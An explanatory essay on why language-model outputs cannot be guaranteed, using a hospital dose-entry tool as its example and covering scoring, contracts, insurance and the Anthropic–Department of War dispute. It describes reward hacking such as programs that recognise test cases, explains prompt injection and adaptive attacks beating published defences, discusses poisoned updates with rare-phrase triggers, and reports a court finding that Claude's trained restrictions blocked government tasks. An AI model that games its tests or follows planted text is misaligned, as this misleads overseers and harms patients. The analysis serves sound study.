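Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested how scoring affects a simple precaution. Each of four models answered 4,326 factual questions twice and declined to answer any question where it judged that its two answers disagreed. The error rates below are calculated from the published scores.

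| Model | Right answers, without → with the precaution | Wrong answers, without → with the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

For GPT-5, the precaution removed about two thirds of the errors, but it would lower the model's score by seven points on a leaderboard that counts right answers. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the precaution improved the results under every rule they tried. Without it, the models still answered too often. With penalties of three or nine points per error, all four scored below zero, so a program that always output "I don't know" would have beaten them.

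Xing, a mathematician writing for ScienceAlert, doubts that better scoring will be enough, because consumers want confident answers and checking for uncertainty takes extra computation. This objection is stronger for a free chatbot than for a hospital, which has good reason to pay for the extra computation.

The problem gets worse when a test score is also the training signal. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earned a reward. If the model is rewarded when its program passes the tests, a correct program earns the reward, but so does one that recognises the test cases and returns the expected values. Researchers call the second outcome reward hacking, and its frequency varies widely between models. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) applies the same reasoning to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training on it rewards numbers and never rewards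 declining to answer, so a model can learn to output a number even where no good answer exists. Tests can also contain errors. The same paper cites an average error rate of 6.49% in the questions of MMLU, a widely used knowledge benchmark.

It is hard to tell from a false answer whether the model lacked the fact or had learned to guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment to distinguish these causes by comparing requests about obscure but real works with requests that have no true answer. The model's ability to retrieve an answer is about equally poor for both, but the honest response differs.

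An integrator can create the same problem without training anything. Suppose the hospital adjusts the tool's instructions to minimise rejections by the ordering system, which rejects any entry without a dose. An instruction never to leave the dose field blank would reduce rejections, but it would also turn "continue usual lamotrigine" into an order for an invented dose.

### Text from an attacker

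An attacker can also cause failures deliberately, by planting text in a document to make a model that reads it depart from its task. This is called prompt injection, and it is possible because the model receives the operator's instructions and the document as one sequence of tokens. Training gives the model a tendency to favour the operator's instructions, but it does not enforce a separation like the one between a database's commands and its contents. A discharge note can include a letter from another clinic or a message from a patient, and the hospital does not control the wording of either.

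Planted text may influence a model even if it contains no instruction. In *AfriSyCo*, presenting an answer assertively made models 20 to 43 percentage points more likely to choose it, depending on the phrasing.

An average failure rate gives no protection here. In ordinary use, the model's failure rate $f(x)$ on an input $x$ matters only in proportion to how often that input occurs. An attacker who can submit any input from a set $A$ replaces those frequencies with a choice, and the relevant number becomes

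$$\max_{x \in A} f(x).$$

Suppose the tool fails on only one kind of note, which makes up one in a million notes. In normal use, the hospital would see such a note about once in five years, but an attacker who discovers this weakness can send one every day. Randomness in the tool's output doesn't help much either, because an attack that works 2% of the time has a 64% chance of working at least once in 50 attempts.

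In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed how misleading fixed tests can be. They retested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The original tests had mainly used ready-made attacks, and for most of the defences the reported attack success rate was near zero. When the team tailored attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The earlier figures may have been accurate, but only for attackers who did not adapt to the defence. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately exclude attacks from their robustness measure, so a good score on it is also weak evidence of security.

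### Failures in unexpected places

A language model that solves hard problems can still fail on easy ones, contrary to what people tend to assume. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) reported this for the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models of the time. Larger models with more training in following instructions gave more right answers overall, but they still failed on some easy tasks, so they were not fully reliable at any level of difficulty. They also more often gave a plausible wrong answer where older models had often avoided the question.

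Those models are long out of date, and part of the pattern has changed. GPT-5-mini declines many questions that OpenAI's earlier o4-mini answered wrongly. On the benchmark in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, o4-mini was wrong more than three quarters of the time, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than GPT-5-mini's.

It is less clear that newer models fail where users expect. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) draws on tests of 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025. The newer models' stated confidence matched their overall success rates more closely, but on open-ended tasks they were no better at giving higher confidence to the tasks they would complete than to those they would fail. If the dose-entry tool is right on 99% of notes and reports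 99% confidence on every one, its confidence is accurate on average but does not help the hospital decide which notes to send to a pharmacist.

### What a proof can cover

Testing every input would remove the uncertainty, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ texts of just ten tokens. Formal verification avoids testing inputs one by one by proving that a property holds for a whole set of them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues did this in *Reluplex* (2017) for parts of a prototype system that prevents aircraft collisions. Each of its networks had 300 processing units and took five numbers as input. Language models are vastly larger, but a greater problem might be that a proof needs a mathematical statement of the property, and nobody can write one for a requirement such as "the dose the prescriber meant".

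Theorems about language models in general do not certify any particular model. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model hallucinates on some inputs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) shows in response that the probability of hallucination can still be made as low as one likes, given enough good data and a suitable algorithm. The two results are compatible because a model can fail on infinitely many inputs that almost never occur. The second result is more relevant to the hospital, but it shows only that suitable data and a suitable algorithm exist, not that anyone can obtain them.

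Interpretability researchers examine the computation inside a model instead of only its outputs. They can identify internal patterns that correspond to particular concepts and alter a pattern to test whether it affects the answer. Some internal signals also help predict whether an answer is true. If researchers found a pattern that made the tool misread an abbreviation, the hospital would have good evidence of a fault. Finding no such pattern would be much weaker evidence that the tool was safe, since researchers may have missed it or it may appear only on notes they did not examine. A signal that predicts errors on 1,000 test notes may also fail on new ones, so it needs testing just as the tool does.

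Proofs are more practical for the conventional software around the model. The hospital could prove that a short program blocks every dose above a drug's maximum, and the proof would hold whatever the model produced. But the program would still allow an order for metoprolol 25 mg once a day for a patient who needs it twice a day.

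## What do providers promise in their contracts, and what do they exclude?

In their standard business contracts, OpenAI and Anthropic do not promise that a model's answers will be right. They sell access to the model and leave the customer to check its answers. A hospital that cannot prove its tool will enter the right dose might want such a promise because it could make the provider pay for some errors, though it would not prevent them by itself.

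### Accuracy

A warranty is a supplier's promise about the quality of what it sells, and a disclaimer is a refusal to make that promise. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic provides its models "as is" and does not warrant that outputs are "accurate, complete or error-free". It also disclaims fitness for a particular purpose, a promise that the law may otherwise imply when the seller knows what the buyer wants the product for. Even if the hospital told Anthropic exactly what its tool does, Anthropic would not be promising that the model suits the job.

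OpenAI promises slightly more. The May 2025 version of its services agreement warrants that the service "will conform in all material respects with the Documentation". Suppose the documentation describes a setting that forces every output into a format the customer chooses. If the hospital used this setting and an output still lacked the dose field, the hospital could claim a breach. But a wrong number in the dose field would satisfy the warranty, and OpenAI separately refuses to guarantee that content will be accurate or that defects will be corrected. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that archives companies' terms, a new version of the agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, and a passage it quotes from that version still contains the refusal.

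In an often-repeated comparison, 17% of AI contracts included warranties tied to documentation, compared with 42% of ordinary software contracts, and 88% of AI contracts capped liability. These percentages mean little without a description of the contracts sampled. They also don't measure how much protection a clause gives. OpenAI's agreement would count among the 17%, although its warranty doesn't cover whether a dose stated in the model's output is correct.

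Both companies make the customer responsible for checking outputs. Anthropic requires customers to decide whether outputs suit their use and where human review is appropriate. Customers must also warn their own users not to rely on factual statements "without independently checking their accuracy". Under these terms, the hospital could still let the tool enter doses that nobody has read, but it would be responsible for that decision. At two minutes a note, having a pharmacist check every entry would take about 6,700 hours a year, the work of roughly four full-time pharmacists.

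The table compares the main clauses. The OpenAI column combines the May 2025 agreement with OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which the company updated on 13 November.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty on output | Service matches its documentation; no guarantee of accuracy | None |
| Duty to check output | Customer evaluates accuracy and suitability | Customer evaluates suitability and warns its users |
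| Availability | No uptime figure in the general terms | "As available"; no promise of uninterrupted use |
| Liability cap | Fees for the 12 months before the event | Fees for the previous 12 months |
| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Changes | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality | New terms 30 days after posting |
| Medical use | "Not intended" for diagnosis or treatment | A qualified person must review treatment recommendations |

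### The liability cap

A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other, however large the loss. Anthropic sets it at "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months". Suppose the hospital pays two cents a note, or $4,000 a year. If one entry in a thousand is wrong, the cap averages $20 for each of the year's 200 errors. OpenAI counts the fees from the twelve months before the event that caused the loss, so a hospital that had been a customer for one month could recover at most about $330.

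Both companies exclude indirect and consequential damages, including lost profits, even below this sum. If the hospital had to close a ward for a week to recheck its orders, it might recover none of the lost income.

OpenAI's liability cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic's standard terms have no such exception and apply the cap to negligence and strict product liability as far as the law allows, which depends on the courts and the country.

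### An indemnity for copyright

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a specified kind of claim. Anthropic promises to defend a customer, and to pay any resulting judgment, if someone alleges that paid use of the service or its outputs "violates any third-party intellectual property right". OpenAI offers a similar indemnity, and neither company's liability cap applies to these indemnities.

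The indemnity is meant for claims like a publisher suing because the hospital's tool reproduced a page from a copyrighted drug handbook. If the tool changed a 5 mg dose to 50 mg and an injured patient sued, the indemnity would not apply, even if the model had clearly caused the error, because the claim would be for injury rather than infringement.

Even the copyright protection has exclusions. Anthropic excludes claims to the extent that they arise from the customer's inputs, from changes to an output, or from combining an output with other companies' technology. The dose-entry tool combines outputs with another company's ordering system, but a claim over a copied page might have little to do with that combination. OpenAI withdraws its protection if the customer ignored a relevant citation or safety feature. Google covers generally available versions of Gemini, but only for paid use, according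 to an extract in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*.

The customer also indemnifies the provider. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI can require a customer to cover third-party claims related to the customer's own application. If the patient sued OpenAI over a wrong dose, the company could ask the hospital to pay for its defence and any damages. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower, covering claims related to the customer's inputs or to use that breaks certain Anthropic rules. The caps do not apply to these indemnities either, so a hospital might owe its provider far more than the $4,000 it could recover.

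### What uptime measures

Some providers commit to keeping a service available for a stated share of each month. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Platform Service Level Agreement (SLA)* sets commitments of 99% to 99.9% for training models, running customers' own models and related services. At 99.5%, a service could be down for 3.6 hours in a 30-day month without breaking the commitment. The hospital's tool would normally handle about 82 notes in that time.

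Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)* covers the two commands that a customer's software uses to get an answer from a Gemini model. It defines downtime as an error rate above 5%, measured on Google's servers. A steady error rate of 4% would delay about 670 of the hospital's notes every month without counting as downtime. A failure of the hospital's own internet connection would not count either.

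An error here is a request that the server fails to complete, so returning "50 mg" where the prescriber wrote "5 mg" does not count as one. The tool could enter a wrong dose for every patient and the service would still have 100% uptime. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 made some answers worse without interrupting service, and a measure like Google's could easily have missed it.

When Google misses its target, the customer's "sole and exclusive remedy" is the financial credits provided for in the service level agreement. These compensate the customer for part of what it paid for the service, but do not cover the cost of the pharmacists who had to enter the waiting doses by hand.

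### Changes to the service and the terms

OpenAI may update its service periodically. If an update "materially reduces" what the service can do, OpenAI notifies the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract with thirty days' notice. The hospital would have a week to test the updated service and decide whether to leave, with no right to keep the old version. An update that raised the share of wrong doses from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000 might not count as a reduction in functionality, in which case OpenAI would not have to notify the hospital.

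Anthropic's policy on retiring models provides for 60 days' notice, but its contract lets the company end the whole agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. Anthropic can suspend access sooner, for example if someone attacks the service, if the law prohibits supplying the customer, or if doing so would materially raise the cost of the service. Anthropic accepts no liability for a customer's losses from a suspension. A hospital that lost access to Fable 5 during the government's export controls in June 2026 could therefore have claimed little compensation.

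ConductAtlas lists a Google Cloud clause that gives customers 12 months' notice of interface changes that would break their existing software. The notice helps the hospital's programmers, but a model can start giving different doses without any change to the interface.

Providers also change their contracts. Google Cloud amended its terms four times between 4 May and 16 July (Google Cloud, 2026). Anthropic's amendments normally take effect 30 days after it posts them, or immediately if they respond to a change in the law. Integrators that keep a dated record of their model's name and settings should also keep a dated copy of the contract.

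### Medical and other high-risk uses

Providers also restrict how customers may use their models. OpenAI states that its services "are not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". It nevertheless sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, whose users must always verify the information and must not rely mainly on the output when making decisions about a patient. OpenAI also makes customers responsible for what its agents do and for overseeing them at a level that fits the possible consequences.

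Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more detailed. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas. If a customer uses a model to recommend starting, stopping or adjusting a medication, "including dose", a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone acts on it. The reviewer remains responsible for its accuracy, and the patient must be told that AI was involved. In 2025 Anthropic said its high-risk requirements applied only where consumers saw a model's output, not to dealings between businesses. The new rules have no such limit, so they apply even if a hospital shows the output only to its staff.

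The policy makes an exception for "carrying out a decision a person has already made", as long as the model exercises no judgment about the individual. The exception probably applies when the tool copies "metoprolol 25 mg twice a day" from a note into the ordering system. But if the note reads "continue usual lamotrigine" and the tool fills in a plausible dose, the model has chosen the dose, and the hospital needs a qualified reviewer. The hospital may not know which case it has until someone reads the note. Under the policy, it would be safest for the tool to leave the field empty whenever a note contains no explicit dose, though the hospital would still have to check that it did.

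Anthropic has stricter rules for equipment that acts on the body. If the ordering system passed doses straight to an infusion pump without human approval, the pump or a separate controller would have to enforce the dose limits independently of the model. A qualified person would also have to be able to watch the pump and stop it at any time.

Google more bluntly forbids any use of its services "for High Risk Activities" in a copy of its terms for US government buyers. If that category includes uses in which a failure could injure someone, as its name suggests, dose entry may not be allowed at all. A hospital would need Google to say in writing whether dose entry is allowed before it built anything.

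### Consumer accounts, trial features and cloud resellers

All of this assumes a standard business contract. A doctor who pastes a note into a personal chatbot account gets weaker protection. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cap the company's liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, so someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120. They expressly disclaim accuracy and "reliability". They also forbid automated access unless it uses a business key or Anthropic has permitted it, so the hospital could not run its tool on a personal subscription.

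Beta features are trial versions that a provider releases before it considers them finished, and they come with the weakest terms. In Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the cap for them is $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less. There is no indemnity, and Anthropic warns that they may not be suitable for production use. OpenAI goes further and accepts no liability at all for beta services, in a clause that ConductAtlas quotes. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2025) prohibited production use without written permission, and in a later version Google Cloud states that Co-Scientist, a research tool, is not "validated or approved for clinical use". A single trial feature inside the dose-entry tool could therefore reduce the hospital's protection, even if the model itself is a finished product. (Google clarified in May 2026 that a trial component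 does not cancel its unrelated commitments for the finished service around it.)

Buying a model through a cloud platform adds another contract. Anthropic accepts no responsibility for the Amazon and Google platforms that host its models, and warns that changes to those platforms may materially affect the customer. The hospital would need to read the cloud company's terms as well as Anthropic's.

A customer may instead buy a finished product from a software company that uses someone else's model. Some of these companies pass the disclaimers on. IPsoft, for example, states that outputs of its AI features "are not tested, verified, endorsed or guaranteed to be accurate". IPsoft also excludes infringement by outputs from the claims it will cover, so a customer could get less copyright protection than it would directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

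### What a large customer can negotiate

Customers with enough bargaining power can negotiate changes to the standard terms. The terms that Google Cloud (2026) filed with the British government's purchasing system mention separately signed versions of the agreement. OpenAI has a separate enterprise agreement for US government agencies that order through a federal purchasing schedule. Anthropic may adapt its usage restrictions for government customers, but this changes what those customers are allowed to do with a model and does not promise them accuracy.

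To get such a promise, a customer has to agree with the supplier on how to measure accuracy. Suppose the hospital picks 1,000 past notes, two pharmacists settle the correct doses in advance, and the tool passes if it gets no more than one wrong. A tool with a true error rate of one in 1,000 would fail this test about 26% of the time, and a tool with three times that error rate would pass about 20% of the time. Both sides would do better with a larger test. They would also have to agree on whether an empty dose field counts as an error, and keep the notes from whoever adjusts the tool so that the supplier can't tune it to the test.

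The contract then needs a consequence if the tool fails. A right to stop paying is worth little to a customer whose fees are $4,000 a year. The hospital could ask the supplier to pay for pharmacists to check entries until the tool passes again, with a separate, higher cap on that cost.

A clause on advance notice should cover changes to filters and serving software as well as new model versions. Notice would not have helped with Anthropic's faults in 2025, because the company did not know about them in advance. For faults like these, the hospital would need the right to repeat the agreed test whenever it suspected a problem.

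Audit rights would help the hospital investigate why doses went wrong in a particular week. It would need records of what changed in the service and how other errors were handled. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI gives customers a copy of independent audit reports once a year on request, but these evaluate its security controls.

A hospital can instead buy an agent as a managed service, in which the supplier sells completed work rather than access to a model. The supplier might charge $2 for each correctly entered note, employ pharmacists to check the doubtful ones, and promise no more than one error in 10,000. The hospital would then have a promise about the result, and the supplier would become the integrator of the model. But if the supplier bought the model on standard terms for $4,000 a year, it could recover at most $4,000 from the provider for bad outputs. It would have to pay anything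 else it owed the hospital from its own funds or insurance, so the hospital should check both before relying on the promise.

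## Why do providers decline to guarantee behaviour?

The supplier of a managed service may promise the hospital correct doses, but the provider of the underlying model makes no such promise to anyone. Providers do not explain this refusal in their contracts. The usual explanations are partly technical and partly commercial. Customers need to distinguish the two, because a commercial refusal may be negotiable, but no supplier can remove a technical limit at any price.

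### No rule for the right answer

A provider can't promise that every output will be right, because nobody has a rule that defines the right output for every input. This limit is technical, so a customer can't remove it by paying more.

A provider could still promise a maximum error rate without promising anything about a particular note, just as a seed company can state that 90% of the seeds in a packet will germinate without knowing which ones. Two pharmacists can agree on the correct doses for a sample of notes even though they can't write a rule that covers every note.

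The lack of a specification also doesn't explain why providers disclaim properties that do have one. Anthropic's standard terms don't warrant that an entry will contain a dose field, which a program can check, or that the provider is still running the weights the customer tested, which the provider can check.

### Inputs the provider does not control

An error rate depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the model. Suppose a provider tests its model on typed notes from general wards and finds one error per 1,000. The hospital then adds scanned notes from a clinic where the rate is 20 per 1,000, and these make up a tenth of the total. The overall rate rises to

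$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 20 = 2.9 \text{ per } 1{,}000,$$

almost three times what the provider measured, with no change to the model. The hospital also writes the instructions and decides which records and tools the model can use, and it can change any of these overnight.

Sometimes the provider can't see the prompts. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic can't see those entered in the US Department of War's systems. When a customer uses a provider's own interface, the prompts pass through the provider's servers. But if a pharmacist later changes "50 mg" to "5 mg" in the model's output, the provider doesn't learn of the correction, so it can't count the error.

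Manufacturers of physical parts handle a similar problem by attaching conditions to their warranties. A pump's warranty might apply only to clean water below 60 °C. A model provider could require a fixed set of instructions, a named snapshot and an agreed population of notes. Because small changes in wording can matter, somebody would have to study each customer's system to write those conditions. A customer that pays $4,000 a year doesn't cover the cost of that work.

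This argument does not apply to the parts that the provider controls, such as its chips, routing and serving software. The faults that degraded Claude's answers in August 2025 were all in Anthropic's infrastructure.

### One error in a thousand hospitals

Customers who share a model can all have losses at once, which makes the losses expensive to cover. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same model, and each has a 1% chance in any year of an error that costs $1 million. The expected total is $10 million a year. If the errors are independent, the total exceeds $20 million in only about 0.15% of years. But if they all come from a single fault that affects either every hospital or none, the total is zero in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year.

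Real cases fall somewhere in between. If each of $n$ customers makes a claim with probability $p$, and any two claims have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of claims $N$ has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(N) = n\,p(1-p)\,[1 + (n-1)\rho].$$

Increasing $\rho$ from 0 to a seemingly negligible 0.01 raises the standard deviation in this example from about 3 claims to about 10.

Whoever promises to pay has to keep enough capital for a bad year. If capital costs 5% a year, holding $20 million adds $1,000 to each hospital's expected loss of $10,000, while holding $1 billion adds $50,000. Every customer shares the same weights, so the guarantee requires the larger reserve and its price rises.

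The all-or-nothing case is too pessimistic for most errors, because hospitals write notes differently and use different instructions. Even the routing fault of August 2025 affected only a minority of requests to one model. There are few past claims from which to estimate $\rho$. Insurers cover hurricanes, which also cause many losses at once, by spreading their business over several regions. An insurer could similarly limit how many of its customers depend on one model, but a provider that guaranteed its own model would have all of its risk in that model.

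### Small fees and large losses

Suppose one of the dose-entry tool's 200 wrong entries each year seriously injures a patient, at a cost of $500,000. To cover that, the provider would have to raise its price per note from two cents to $2.52.

This reason is entirely commercial, because a provider could offer the higher price and let customers choose. The hospital might well decline, because pharmacists paid $60 an hour could check every entry for about $400,000 a year, and this would prevent many of the injuries rather than compensate for them afterwards. The hospital can also see which patients and drugs carry the most risk, so it can probably reduce the harm more cheaply than the provider can.

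A single price for all customers wouldn't work either. A warranty that added $2.50 to each request would be cheap for the riskiest hospitals but far too expensive for a company that summarises restaurant reviews. If only the riskiest customers bought it, the price would have to rise again. A hospital that expected full compensation would also have less reason to pay for pharmacists.

None of this explains why providers promise nothing. If the provider refunded $1 per wrong entry, it would pay the hospital $200 a year, or 5% of the fees. That wouldn't compensate an injured patient, but it would give the provider a reason to count errors.

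### An older habit

Software suppliers disclaimed warranties long before language models existed. The GNU General Public License of 1991, which covers much free software, makes users bear the entire risk of a program's quality. American sales law has long let sellers exclude implied warranties with words such as "as is". These terms covered conventional programs that normally gave the same output for the same input, so the peculiarities of language models can't be the main reason for them. Suppliers could sell one program cheaply for thousands of uses partly because they accepted no responsibility for how it performed in any of them.

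In its *National Cybersecurity Strategy* of March 2023, the Biden administration proposed a law to stop software publishers with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract. The proposal addressed insecure software, but the same reasoning applies to language models, because a customer with no bargaining power can't refuse a term that every supplier uses.

### The case for a narrow warranty

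Critics of the disclaimers also argue that a provider knows its model better than any customer can. The provider chose the training data, ran the internal tests and receives complaints from thousands of customers, while the hospital sees only its own notes. A provider's willingness to offer a warranty would give customers some evidence of the model's quality, because a warranty would cost less to offer on a dependable model than on a poor one.

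The most practical proposals cover what the provider can measure and control. The provider could promise to keep a snapshot's weights and serving software unchanged for a year, or to report known faults within a week. It could also promise that accuracy on a stated set of tests won't fall below the published figure. This last promise is weaker than it sounds, because the provider could tune the model to the tests.

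Performance guarantees backed by insurance are a good test of this case, since the insurer loses money if it has misjudged the error rate. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses from underperforming AI tools. Armilla assesses the system first, and the policy pays if performance later falls below the assessed level. The Financial Times gave the example of a chatbot whose share of correct answers drops from 95% to 85%.

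Under one possible guarantee for the hospital, pharmacists would check 10,000 of the tool's entries once a year, and the insurer would pay $100,000 if more than 20 were wrong. If the true error rate is one in 1,000, the insurer pays in about 0.16% of years, or $160 a year on average. If the rate has risen to three in 1,000, it pays in about 96% of years. The risk is therefore cheap to cover as long as the tool doesn't change. But checking the entries takes 333 hours at two minutes each, which costs about $20,000 at the same hourly rate, five times what the hospital pays for the model.

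So the critics are right that someone can price a guarantee of narrow, measured behaviour. But these guarantees usually cover a particular application with a known task, and the natural buyer is the company that built or runs it. They are therefore weaker evidence that the provider of a general-purpose model could promise the same to every customer. They also pay out when performance falls, which is different from compensating anyone the errors have injured.

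### Insurers' exclusions

Other insurers have been withdrawing cover for AI losses. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. One removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from a business's general liability policy when the harm arises from generative AI. The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for some professional and management policies. It applies to almost any use of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to use such exclusions. AIG said at the time that it had no plans to use them.

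The insurers' main worry was correlated loss. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company whose AI agent went wrong, but not a provider's mistake that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

Insurers may exclude a risk even if it is insurable. They wrote their older policies without AI in mind, and may want to end any unintended cover and sell AI cover separately at a price that reflects the risk, much as they did with cyberattacks. The hospital first needs to check its own policies for AI exclusions, including its malpractice cover, which is usually separate from general liability. If those policies exclude AI, the hospital could have no warranty from the provider and no insurer to pay a claim.

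### Anthropic refuses a use

A disclaimer lets customers use a model at their own risk. Anthropic went further with the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). It prohibited two uses, one of them because it considered its models too unreliable.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Department asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". The US District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it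 out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive refused to supply the company's models for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Department on making the models more reliable, but the Department had not accepted.

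The objection to surveillance was mainly about values. Amodei called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democracy, even where current law allows it. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* kept this objection separate from the one about reliability, and described surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. A more reliable model would remove the reliability objection, but it might make the surveillance more effective.

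The claim about weapons is plausible, because an enemy can search for inputs on which a model fails. But Amodei's statement gives no error rate, test result or threshold for when a model would be good enough. Anthropic asked the Department to accept its judgement of a military risk without supporting figures. According to an account of the February meeting that nobody disputed in court, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the Department. He did not argue that the models were reliable enough.

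### Black box, drift and control

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Emil Michael, an under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, set out the Department's technical case in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also argued that Claude could drift, or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the company might disable or alter it during an operation.

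Michael also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this to media reports that the company had raised concerns with the contractor, Palantir, about the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the Department had misunderstood. Amodei had told the Department before the designation that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

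The evidence in the California case contradicted much of the memorandum. Once Anthropic hands over a model, it cannot view, change or shut down that model on the Department's systems. A deployed model is static, so it can't degrade as new data arrives. To change it, Anthropic must train and supply a replacement. Cloud companies and the Department test each replacement with prompts that imitate real tasks before operational use, without Anthropic's supervision. The Department later told the court that real-time access was not its true concern, and focused on the risk that Anthropic would deliver a "poisoned" update.

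That remaining worry is partly justified, because a test of several thousand prompts would probably miss a behaviour that one rare phrase triggers, whether someone planted it or it came from training by accident. But the worry applies to every supplier of such models, so replacing Claude with a competitor's model would not remove it. The Department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, which left its distrust of the company as the only difference.

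### Two rulings under two statutes

Hegseth had used two laws with different definitions of a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
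| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Department, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California had already granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March, according to Lawfare's Roger Parloff. In August she found that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at openly insisting on a contract term. The court also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The Department weakened its own case on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, when Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Lin stressed that the Department remained free to choose another supplier.

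Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, thought the ruling gave too little weight to an operational problem. He argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the Department faces real uncertainty when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses of it.

The appeals court in Washington took that uncertainty seriously. At the May hearing, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the supplier could justify the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In September, the same two judges formed the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They pointed out that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude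 had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something. The company's actions could meet that definition without any hostile intent. When Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch, the judges replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Department can't keep using models "trapped in amber". The court also found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

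Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In her reading, the law covers deliberate subversion by deceptive means, and Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA similarly argues that contractors' ordinary licence terms could now count as a security risk.

The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggest. According to Bot Mutiny, the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute but held that this reading did not govern the broader one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court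 to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### When a refusal is the dangerous failure

The contractual question was who decides which lawful uses to allow, and the political question was whether the government had punished a critic. A company could win on both even if its model were unreliable. Neither court decided whether Claude, or any other model, is reliable enough to control a weapon.

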